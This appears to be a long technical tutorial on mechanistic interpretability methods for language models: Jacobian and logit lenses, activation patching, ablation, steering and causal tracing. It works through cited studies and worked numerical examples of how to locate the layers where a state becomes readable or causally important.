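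*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the documentation for a set of published lenses, warns that recording a layer's input instead of its output gives the neighbouring layer's matrix. That matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one, so the error is easy to mistake for noise. These lenses also leave out the first four positions and the last, and they use the second-to-last layer as the target. Gurnee and colleagues chose the same target because including the last layer sometimes made the word lists noisier. Their code is open, and the website Neuronpedia runs the lens on open-weight models, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

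The constructed five-layer model from the introduction shows how the lenses differ. The table gives the layers at which each method detects the bit, assuming that the model's components respond linearly and that the text used to fit the lenses works in the same way as the example.

| Method | At the source | At the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Swapping the whole vector | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 |
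| Logit lens | never | 5 |
| Tuned lens | never | 3 to 5 |
| Jacobian lens | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 |

The logit lens doesn't show the bit until layer 5 because u and v don't affect the unembedding's output. The tuned lens doesn't pick up the source because the bit has no effect on the token directly after it. The Jacobian lens matches the swap because both measure effects on the output. They match less closely in a real model because a direction's effects can vary with context and J(l) contains only their average.

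### When the average derivative is a good map

The Jacobian lens replaces all the remaining layers with one matrix, so it assumes that their effect is roughly linear and roughly the same in every context. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when that matrix is the best linear map available. Let f(h) be the average of the final-layer vectors at the present and later positions. If h follows a normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

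average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the matrix that an ordinary least-squares regression of f(h) on h would find. Real activations are not normally distributed, and the output also depends on the other positions, so the two matrices differ in practice.

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that a regression picks up whatever tends to occur with a concept, including conclusions that the model computes only in later layers. A derivative describes the effect of a very small increase in the concept, too small to trigger that later computation. This would explain why the tuned lens skips to the answer more than the Jacobian lens does.

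Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelt words. On the two-step questions, removing its directions from the stream also changed the output about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the paper attributes to its purpose. Nanda notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests, so most of the gain comes from including effects on later tokens.

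However, a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Yan and colleagues found that many of the strongest effects run from a position to itself or its near neighbours, which biases the lens towards words the model is about to write. The lens recovered intermediate concepts better when they used only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects.

### Three regimes by depth

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100 by relative depth, so L38 is 38% of the way through the model. They first compared the word directions between layers using centred kernel alignment. This measures whether words with similar directions at one layer also have similar directions at another, and it is unaffected by any rotation that all the directions share. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a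 long middle block and a short final one. Four further statistics put the boundaries at about L38 and L92.

| Statistic | Before L38 | L38 to L92 | After L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's predicted next token | almost never through most of the regime | rises slowly | rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores (zero for a normal distribution, high when a few words stand out) | near zero | high | falls |
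| How often nearby positions share a top word, compared with shuffled positions | near the shuffled level | highest | falls back towards it |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the word directions span | small | large | rises a little further |

In the early regime, the lists are mostly noise. In the middle regime, they contain concepts that persist over several positions and often differ from the next word. When the model copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to think about citrus fruits, "orange" was the top word at a range of middle layers, and in the last layers the top word was the next piece of the sentence. Where the late regime begins is partly a matter of judgement, because the paper gives no principled way to separate an intermediate concept from preparation for the next word. Sampling layers also makes the transitions look sharper than they are,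 and in some models they were more gradual.

In the middle regime, the lens can show the steps of a calculation in order. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the lens's list at around L71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. To check these timings without the lens, the researchers took the average vector for prompts with a different intermediate value, subtracted the average for the true value, and added the difference to the residual stream at one layer. This redirected the answer at around L71 for 21, at around L79 for 42, and only in the last few layers for 49.

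### How much the word directions account for

There are more words than dimensions, so some combination of word directions can reproduce any vector exactly. Counting the word directions in a vector is therefore meaningful only if there is a limit on how many the combination can use. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each vector as a sum of K word directions with non-negative weights. They increased K until adding another word direction improved the approximation less than adding one from a random set of the same size. The resulting K, which they call the occupancy, was near zero in the first third of the model and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle regime.

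These 25 directions never explained more than 10% of the vector's variance beyond what random directions could explain. The word list therefore leaves out most of what the residual stream carries at any layer.

Occupancy also counts directions, so one idea can be counted several times if several related words stand for it. In lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared among the top 25 at any given comma when appearances at any middle layer counted, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not reached yet, so the lens was evidently picking up the category. When the list switched to a new category, the old words disappeared from the readout within a few words.

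### A test with ambiguous countries

All four boundary statistics come from the lens, so the boundary at L38 could be a property of the lens and not of the model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change at the same depth by another method. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

e(α) = (1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

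They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and varied α from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A). At every layer they measured how far the vector at that position had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

s(α) = (h(α) − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer. In the early layers it rose smoothly with α, so an equal mix of A and B gave a vector about halfway between the vectors for pure A and pure B. From around L38 the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other at a threshold α.

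The change was more gradual across layers than across values of α. The paper also measures how much α must increase to take s from 10% to 90%, which would be 0.8 if s were exactly proportional to α. The required increase became much smaller between about L21 and L42, so L38 is near the end of this sharpening.

An average share of 0.5 could mean that every vector lay in the middle or that half lay at each end. To tell which, the researchers fixed α at the most ambiguous value for each pair and looked at individual sentences. In the early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, the share for the part of the vector along the word directions was near 0 or 1 in most sentences, while the share for the rest of the vector was often still in between. By the middle of the band, both parts were mostly close to one country or the other.

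### Why the early readout may be empty

The experiment is evidence that how the model processes a country's name really changes, but it does not show that the early layers lack concepts a lens should find. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know why the lens finds nothing in those layers. The relevant concepts may not have formed yet, or they may be present in a form that the lens cannot detect because it uses an average derivative taken all the way to the end of the model.

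Their own data suggest that the lens is at least part of the problem. In the very early layers, neither country ranked highly even when the input was unambiguous. Yet the embedding had already supplied the country's identity, and the vector moved steadily as α changed. The word directions at these depths also occupy only a small part of the stream's space, which makes words hard to distinguish with the lens.

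Yan and colleagues point to another cause. In Qwen3-8B, they measured the error from treating the remaining layers as linear and the error from activations that are not normally distributed. Both errors shrank toward the output, so the matrix is least reliable in the early layers, where the lists look empty. A probe on those layers can help decide between the two explanations for a particular state.

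### Replications and criticism

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages. They considered the core claims replicated, but several layer-wise details differed. The similarity between layers showed four or five overlapping bands instead of three distinct blocks. The multilingual and misspelling tests worked, but the rhyme and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks errors in the replication or a weaker model could explain these failures. The arithmetic failure matters most for working out at which layer each state appears, because that test had the clearest sequence of intermediate results.

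Two-step factual questions also gave a weaker result in Qwen than in Claude. If the model first finds "France" and then "Paris", swapping the direction for "France" should work better than swapping the one for "Paris" at layers between the two steps. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 points of depth earlier than swapping the answer. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris were related by simple vector addition, so the model may not have needed two steps.

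*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports a much more negative result. The logit lens outperformed the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. However, the main test was recovering the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was already the worst of the three lenses at this in the original paper. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens did worse in a second test too, on words one to five tokens ahead. That result is harder to dismiss because the Jacobian lens takes later tokens into account. Neither test measured how well the lenses recover intermediate concepts that don't appear in the model's output.

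The same replication shows how a ranking score can mislead. With all but the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries set to zero, the lens won on that score at 7 of 11 layers. But over 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens often rank well by default, so anyone scoring a lens should also read the tokens it returns.

All three lenses work poorly on words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. For "blackmail", the Jacobian lens could show only "black". Many models also split numbers into single digits, so no lens can list 21 as one item for those models. Gurnee and colleagues tried an alternative that averages the stream just before a given word would appear and whitens the difference from other words, much like the whitened probes described earlier. It handled longer words well, but sometimes skipped intermediate steps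 and showed the answer, as the tuned lens does.

The boundaries found in Claude are therefore only a starting point for other models. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, read every model at two-thirds of its depth, for example at layer 42 of 64. Choosing the layer in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever layer gives the best result, but the right depth may still differ between models.

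### What the readout dates

When a word reaches the top of a lens's list, the state has become aligned with a word the model could output. The model may have computed the same content many layers earlier in another form, since much of the computation in middle layers uses directions other than the output directions. At the start of the middle regime, the Jacobian lens's word directions are almost perpendicular to the logit lens's, and their average cosine similarity rises to about 0.7 over the next 20 points of depth. The same content can therefore first appear at different layers in the two lenses.

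Some states affect the output without appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with lines of limited width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right column, which requires keeping track of the line's length, yet number words were almost entirely absent from the readout. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, at twenty positions in one passage. In a separate test, past-tense sentences moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" ranked low in the readout.

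If the readout is not a false positive, the information entered the stream at that position by the layer where the word appears, but it may have entered earlier. Finding the earliest layer requires a probe trained for the state itself at the same position, with the controls needed whenever a probe is used to find the layer where a state becomes decodable.

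## Finding the layers at which an intervention changes the output

To find out whether later layers use what a probe or lens reads, a researcher changes the stream at one layer, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve of how much the output changes, which the researcher uses to find the intervention onset and the causal peak. Three kinds of intervention are common. Patching copies in activations from another run, ablation removes part of the stream, and steering adds a chosen direction to it.

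### Patching step by step

Patching needs two similar prompts that lead to different answers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets non-experts run these experiments, uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Here the first prompt is the donor and the second is the recipient.

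1. Run the donor prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Run the recipient prompt and record the scores of both answers.
3. Run the recipient prompt again. At one layer and position, replace the vector with the donor's vector from the same place, then let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer, and the whole procedure for many pairs of prompts.

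If the model now answers "Paris", the donor's vector was enough to carry the difference between the prompts at that layer and position.

The choice of prompts determines which state the curve follows. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation traces the language. Patching does not detect anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a place. The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that every position has a counterpart. This takes some care because a single word can span several tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four.

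Patching is useful only from the first token that differs between the two runs onwards, because their vectors are identical before it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models come to add citations, therefore leaves out the earlier positions.

Researchers can patch one layer at a time or several neighbouring layers together. After a single-layer patch, the next layers may copy the recipient's information back from other positions. Patching a window of layers prevents this, so it often has a larger effect. But a five-layer window centred on layer 10 covers layers 8 to 12, so an onset found with it can't be attributed to layer 10 alone. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how vision-language models read values from bar charts, uses single layers and windows of two and four.

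Layer numbers also need checking, because some papers replace a layer's output and others its input, which shifts the curve by one layer. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), "layer 36" means the input to the final normalisation, after all the layers have run.

It is also possible to patch only part of a vector. One method, distributed alignment search, trains a matrix R with perpendicular columns of length one and sets

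h′ = h + R·Rᵀ·(h_donor − h)

so that only the part of the vector within a small subspace changes. Training chooses the subspace that best produces the expected answer, and this can exploit routes the model does not normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that whole-vector patches kept 90% of their effect when the attention weights were frozen, whereas the unintended effects of learned patches came largely through changed attention. A whole-vector patch involves no training, so it is the better first measurement.

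### Scoring the change

The usual score is the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). To compare layers and prompts, researchers convert it into a recovery score:

R = (LD_patched − LD_recipient) / (LD_donor − LD_recipient)

Suppose the three runs give these logits:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Recipient | 11 | 17 | −6 |
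| Recipient after the patch | 15 | 13 | 2 |

The recovery is (2 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.8. A score of 0 means the patch left the recipient's preference unchanged, and 1 means it fully reproduced the donor's preference. Scores can also be negative or above 1. Keeping these scores, as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* does, is best because raising negative scores to zero would make an ineffective patch look slightly effective on average.

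The choice of score can change the onset. In the same example, a patch at an earlier layer that raises the logit difference from −6 to −2 has a recovery of 0.4. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, this patch would raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.2% to 12%, a recovery of only 0.12 when measured by probability. The model would still answer "Rome", so accuracy would not change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences for exploratory work because each layer adds to the residual stream and so contributes roughly additively to the logits. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, add that probability can hide components that work against the right answer, since a probability already near zero can hardly fall.

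Logit differences can also be misleading when a patch simply disrupts the model. In the example, a patch that left both logits at 12 would score 0.6, although it raised the logit for "Paris" by only one. Reporting the two logits separately reveals the problem. Patching from a donor unrelated to the state is also a useful control, because it disturbs the model without supplying the right information.

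Answers that span several tokens need a different score. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* sums the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and compares the totals. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models compare numbers, one measure checks only the first digit, so it also counts answers that have the right first digit but are wrong after it.

If the two prompts in a pair have nearly equal logit differences, the denominator of the recovery score is close to zero, and that pair's score can dominate the average. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) avoids this by dividing the average effect by the average reference effect, and it recalculates both averages each time it resamples the prompts to estimate uncertainty.

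### Necessity and sufficiency

Papers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour under study clean and the other corrupted. Patching activations from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching from corrupted to clean tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary to maintain it. The results of the two tests can differ, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits in which a component C depends on A and B.

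| Circuit | Restore only A | Corrupt only A |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | no effect | behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | behaviour returns | no effect |

A second circuit is common in practice because models have backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other parts of the model compensated for about 70% of the effect lost when one component was disabled. A component may therefore matter a great deal in the normal run but look fairly unimportant in a necessity test.

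Sufficiency tests are biased towards late layers, because a clean activation from a late layer contains the results of the clean run's earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" but restoring only the head's output does not, even though corrupting either one stops the model from predicting "Prize".

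Some studies patch in both directions and report only the average. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for a model's judgement of whether its training made it safer or riskier. Averaging reduces noise, but a score of 0.5 could mean a partial effect in both directions or a full effect in one and none in the other. Plotting the two curves separately would distinguish these cases.

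### Ablation

Ablation needs only one prompt. The simplest version sets a component's output to zero. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs is usually better, since zero may be a value the component never produces. To remove only a direction d of length one, a researcher can set

h′ = h − (h·d − m)·d

where m is the average of h·d over the dataset. This gives every input the same value along d and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

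Ablations of a single layer also differ in how many later layers they directly affect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, compare skipping a layer with subtracting its contribution only from the input to one chosen later layer. Skipping changes the input to every later layer, so a large effect could come through any of them. The subtraction tests whether the chosen layer depends on the earlier layer's contribution.

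The control for an ablation is to remove a comparable component chosen at random. Removing a component does much more damage in some layers than in others, so the random component should come from the same layer, as in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. Zhang and colleagues removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B in order of a score for how much each head combines information. Accuracy fell most when they removed the highest-scoring heads, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the lowest-scoring heads.

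In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that MLP, that seemed to perform addition. Ablating these neurons (setting them to zero) reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Within this MLP, the 28 neurons are therefore necessary for most of the model's accuracy on sums and nearly sufficient for it.

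### Steering and the size of the step

Steering adds a direction to the stream. With d as a direction of length one, n(l) as the typical length of the residual stream vector at layer l, and c as the chosen strength, the steered vector is

h′ = h + c·n(l)·d

The factor n(l) is there because the stream's length grows with depth. Suppose the length is 10 at layer 5 and 200 at layer 30. A fixed step of 20 would then be twice the stream's length at layer 5 but a tenth of it at layer 30. The early step would probably disrupt the model and the late one might do almost nothing, so the curve would partly show how the stream's length changes.

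*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each step by the norm of the vector it changes, and tests strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes each step a fixed fraction of the stream's norm at that layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses an unscaled coefficient in its experiments but reports the step's size relative to the average norm at the layer.

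Scaling the step to the stream's length does not make layers fully comparable. In the example, a step of half the stream's length at layer 5 has a length of 5. If it reaches layer 30 unchanged, it makes up only 2.5% of the stream there, and later layers may also have partly undone it. A component that reads the direction at layer 30 would respond far more to a step scaled the same way but added at layer 29. Researchers should therefore test several strengths at every layer and check whether the effect always peaks at the same layer.

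Adding any large enough vector to the internal state changes the output, so the effect of a steering vector needs to be compared with the effects of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. Several random vectors give a range of effects, and the intervention onset is the first layer where the steering vector's effect reliably exceeds that range.

Random directions are a fairly weak control, however, because the residual stream varies mostly along a small share of its dimensions. A random direction lies mainly outside them, where changes may not affect later layers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* adds a harder test, in which a direction for Paris should raise the score of Paris-related words relative to Tokyo-related ones, a direction for Tokyo should do the opposite, and random directions should do neither.

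### Why the peak depends on the intervention

Suppose two prompts differ in only one token, which is not the last. Before layer 1, replacing the recipient's vector at this token with the donor's makes the two inputs identical, so recovery is 1. After the last layer, the same swap has no effect and recovery is 0, because the output is computed by applying the unembedding to the final position's vector only.

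The final position gives the opposite result. Both prompts have the same token there, so before layer 1 a swap replaces a vector with an identical one and recovery is 0. After the last layer, the vector at this position alone determines the output, so recovery is 1.

These four values follow from how a transformer is built, so an untrained one would produce them too. The causal peak is at the beginning for one swap and at the end for the other, even though the model and the state are the same. Swapping every position at once gives a recovery of 1 at every layer however the model distributes the information, so this result can't show whether a representation is distributed. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, reports recovery of about 100% at every layer from such a swap and describes it as consistent with a highly distributed representation.

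What the experiment can reveal is the shape of the curve between its two ends. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped names in a model's input and measured how far restoring the original vectors brought back its preference for the correct description. Restoring the vectors at the names gave these results:

| Layer | 12 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

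The high values at layers 12 and 15 show that the information was at the names and that other positions had yet to read it. They don't mean that the model computed the names' identity at those layers, since it was in the embeddings from the start. A group of marker tokens read the names in layers 13 to 16, and restoring the names after that had no effect. Restoring the marker tokens before layer 13 had no effect either, because they then read the wrong names again.

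The first layer at which an intervention has an effect can also depend on which change in the output counts as an effect. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gave the 80-layer Llama 3 70B short stories in which two characters fill two containers with different drinks, and asked it what one character believed a container held. In one test, the answer was "coffee" in the recipient story and "tea" in the donor story, which introduced its characters and containers in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the recipient's whole vector at the last token with the donor's.

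Patching at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the recipient story. The donor's vector at these layers evidently indicated which of the two drinks to look up, but did not yet contain the drink. The model gave the donor's answer, "tea", only when the replacement came after layer 56. Counting only "tea" would put the onset at a relative depth of about 0.7, while also counting "beer" would put it at 0.43 or a little earlier. Swapping vectors at the drink tokens gave another range, layers 33 to 38.

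### Patching what one layer adds

To find where the model writes a state, researchers can patch a layer's contribution and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. The constructed five-layer model from the introduction shows the difference. "Yes" means the swap reverses the answer.

| Layer | Whole vector at source | Contribution at source | Whole vector at final position | Contribution at final position |
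|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes |

Swapping contributions identifies the three layers that write the bit or something computed from it. Swapping whole vectors also identifies layers 2 and 4, which only leave that information in place.

Researchers often patch a layer's attention output and MLP output separately. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* also isolates the effect of a head's values by keeping the recipient's attention weights and replacing only the values the head receives from chosen tokens.

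Contribution patches are harder to interpret in real models. Several layers may each write part of a state, so no single patch has much effect. Patching a layer that only amplifies what earlier layers wrote will also change the output, because that layer's contribution in the donor run depends on the donor's earlier layers.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used a different method to find the layer by which a computation is complete. In prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the vectors at the name from a chosen layer l onward, so that every later layer receives the layer-l vectors at that position. The earliest l at which the model still answers "German" is the point after which it needs no further processing of the name. Ordinary patching can't show this, because the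 later layers continue to process the patched vector.

They then looked for earlier layers that the name's vector could skip. They filled the skipped layers with vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, so that later tokens could not get the answer from them. In the paper's illustration, Merkel's vector can jump from the embedding to layer 4 and from there to layer 8, and nothing after layer 9 is needed. Across Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts required several layers, which were often not adjacent. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and larger than the first, that led to the same answer. For such facts, the model does not retrieve the answer at any single layer.

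### Causal tracing

In the best-known early patching study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a method they called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, and restored one internal vector at a time to its value without the noise. The noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. They also found strong effects at the end of the prompt in the last layers, and called this unsurprising.

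The early site was the new finding. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6, so Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. The position of the peak probably also has a simpler cause. Many subjects have several tokens, and the noise affected all of them. Restoring only the last subject token in an early layer leaves the others corrupted, so the effect can become large only once that token has gathered information from the rest.

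Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment, replacing each subject with a similar one instead of adding noise to it. The clear peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across window sizes, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swaps did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swaps where possible, although they do not call the noise results illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did.

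Patching several layers together inflated the peak further. The joint effect was 1.40 times the sum of the single-layer effects for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 layers and 1.59 times for 10 layers. Patching single layers produced a fairly weak peak.

### The months task

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) compared two steering interventions across all layers. Their main task has 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is", one for each combination of twelve intervals and twelve months. They took the month with the highest logit as the model's answer, ignoring all other tokens. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 95% of the prompts, Mistral 7B on 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B on 70%.

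The input-side intervention changes the starting month. At each layer, the researchers averaged the month-token vectors over all prompts for each starting month. To change January to February, they added February's average minus January's to the vector at the month token. They changed the interval the same way, for example from "two" to "five". The output-side intervention changes the vector at the last token of the prompt. The researchers grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted, averaged the last-token vectors in each group, and added the difference between two groups' averages.

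Both interventions should change the answer from an old month γ to a new month γ′. The score is the resulting change in preference:

C = [logit(γ′) − logit(γ)] after − [logit(γ′) − logit(γ)] before

The researchers steered every prompt towards each alternative month and averaged the scores. In all three models, steering the starting month had most of its effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and steering the last token had most of its effect in roughly the last third. Steering the interval also worked only in the earlier range of layers. Without the interval result, the effect of steering the starting month could have been due to the starting month and the answer both being months.

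Haim and McNamee put the switch at the intermediate layer where the curves for interval steering and output steering came closest together. They then repeated the experiment with two similar tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Llama accuracy | Mistral accuracy | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 144 | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Days of the week | 49 | 86% | 59% | 77% |
| Hours on a clock | 144 | 95% | 80% | 76% |

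All three tasks showed the same two phases. With a second rule, based on where the smoothed curves crossed, the estimated switch points agreed across tasks to within 2.5% of the model's depth.

A further experiment tested the direction and length of a token's vector separately. The researchers replaced the vector's direction with the average direction for the target and kept its original length. At the last token, this still changed the answer in the late phase. At the month and interval tokens, it had little effect at any layer, apart from small effects in one model's early layers. Changing only the length had no systematic effect anywhere.

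The weak result at the input is surprising. Each layer normalises the vector before using it, so giving "January" the direction of "February" at the embedding should be almost the same as typing "February". The failure of length changes is less surprising, at least at the end of the model, where the final normalisation removes any difference in length before the unembedding.

### How much of the switch follows from the positions

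Much of the two-phase pattern was certain in advance. Every "January" token has the same embedding, so adding the difference between the "February" and "January" averages before layer 1 turns it into exactly "February", and the model answers the question for February. After the last layer, no further computation uses the month token's state, so steering it cannot change the output. The last token is always "is", so before layer 1 its average is the same for every predicted month and the output-side steering vector is zero. After the last layer, this vector goes straight to the unembedding, and because it is computed from the model's own predictions, it very likely favours the new month.

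The input curve therefore had to fall to zero and the output curve had to rise from zero. Because they had to cross somewhere, the existence of a switch point is not a finding. Its location also depends on the lengths of the steering vectors. Doubling the length of the output-side vectors would strengthen their effect and probably move the crossing to an earlier layer.

Haim and McNamee's empirical findings are that the change was abrupt, occurred around two thirds of the way through the model, and was similar across three models and three tasks. The curves could instead have changed gradually over the whole depth. However, the three tasks use nearly the same sentence and the same kind of arithmetic, and all three models are of similar size. Two thirds is not a general boundary, because the onset differed in other experiments. Swaps at the last token took effect from a relative depth of 0.43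 in Prakash and colleagues' stories and 0.47 in the choice between "able" and "unable". In the board-game study described in the introduction, the onset came after 0.75.

The paper doesn't report a control that steers along random directions of equal length. This omission matters because an intervention can get a positive score without making the new month more likely than the others. Before steering, the old month has the highest logit. If the new month's logit starts 8 below that, an intervention that only makes all the months equally likely scores 8. Random directions would show how much of each curve comes from such disruption.

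Feucht and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B show that the number of phases a study finds also depends on which interventions it includes. They trained subspace patches at the last token for prompts such as "What month is six months after August?". The interval reached the last token at layer 15 of 32. Swapping the starting month there worked almost perfectly just before the layer-18 MLP, but the success rate was about 80 points lower after that MLP. Swapping the answer worked from that layer on. So between the layers where steering the input tokens works and those where steering the answer works, the last token holds the question's inputs but not yet its answer. Neither of Haim and McNamee's interventions targets this stage.

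Feucht and colleagues could swap the answer at a relative depth of just under 0.6, somewhat before Haim and McNamee's output steering took over. The prompts and methods differ, but how Haim and McNamee built their steering vectors may contribute to the delay. Llama first computes an ordinary sum, 14 for six months after August, and converts it to February in later layers. When Feucht and colleagues moved the layer-18 state from months prompts into prompts such as "6+8=", the model wrote the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Haim and McNamee grouped prompts by the predicted month, so their February group mixes sums of 2 and 14. The group's average may be a poor steering vector until the model has converted both sums to February.

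## Comparing where a state can be read with where it matters

The probe curve and the intervention curve for a state often disagree, sometimes only because of how they were measured. In the constructed five-layer model, for example, probing at one position and swapping at another produced a two-layer gap that did not exist at either position.

### Drawing both curves on one axis

Both measurements should use the same model, inputs, token positions and variable. The simplest way to arrange this is to start from pairs of prompts that differ only in the variable of interest. Some of the pairs serve to train a probe that tells the two values apart. At every layer, the researcher then tests the probe and runs the patch on the remaining pairs, and puts both results on a scale from 0 to 1:

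P = (probe accuracy − control accuracy) / (1 − control accuracy)

R = recovery with the matching donor − recovery with an unrelated donor

We can compare the layers at which the two curves rise and fall, but their heights are still not comparable because P = 0.5 and R = 0.5 mean different things.

A third curve helps explain any gap. It comes from a subspace patch, which copies only the part of the donor's vector along the probe's direction w, and so changes only what the probe reads. If the whole-vector patch works at a layer but the subspace patch fails, later layers use something at that position, but not mainly along w. If both fail, a better direction is unlikely to help, and the next step is to look at other positions or layers.

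The probe and the patch must also act on the same stored vector. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that for one family of transformers, the standard list of saved activations ends with the vector after the final normalisation. An intervention on the last layer's output changes the vector before that normalisation. The software doesn't warn about this difference, which affects the end of the model, where many claims about late readability apply.

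The choice of best probe layer can be arbitrary too. On bracket sequences, Jiang's probes reached exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers. In a four-layer Mamba, a sequence model without attention, the best layer was the third in some training runs and the fourth in others. Removing the probe's direction reduced the accuracy above chance by 12% to 14% at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth, so the measured effect depended on which of the tied layers was chosen. Jiang uses the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum.

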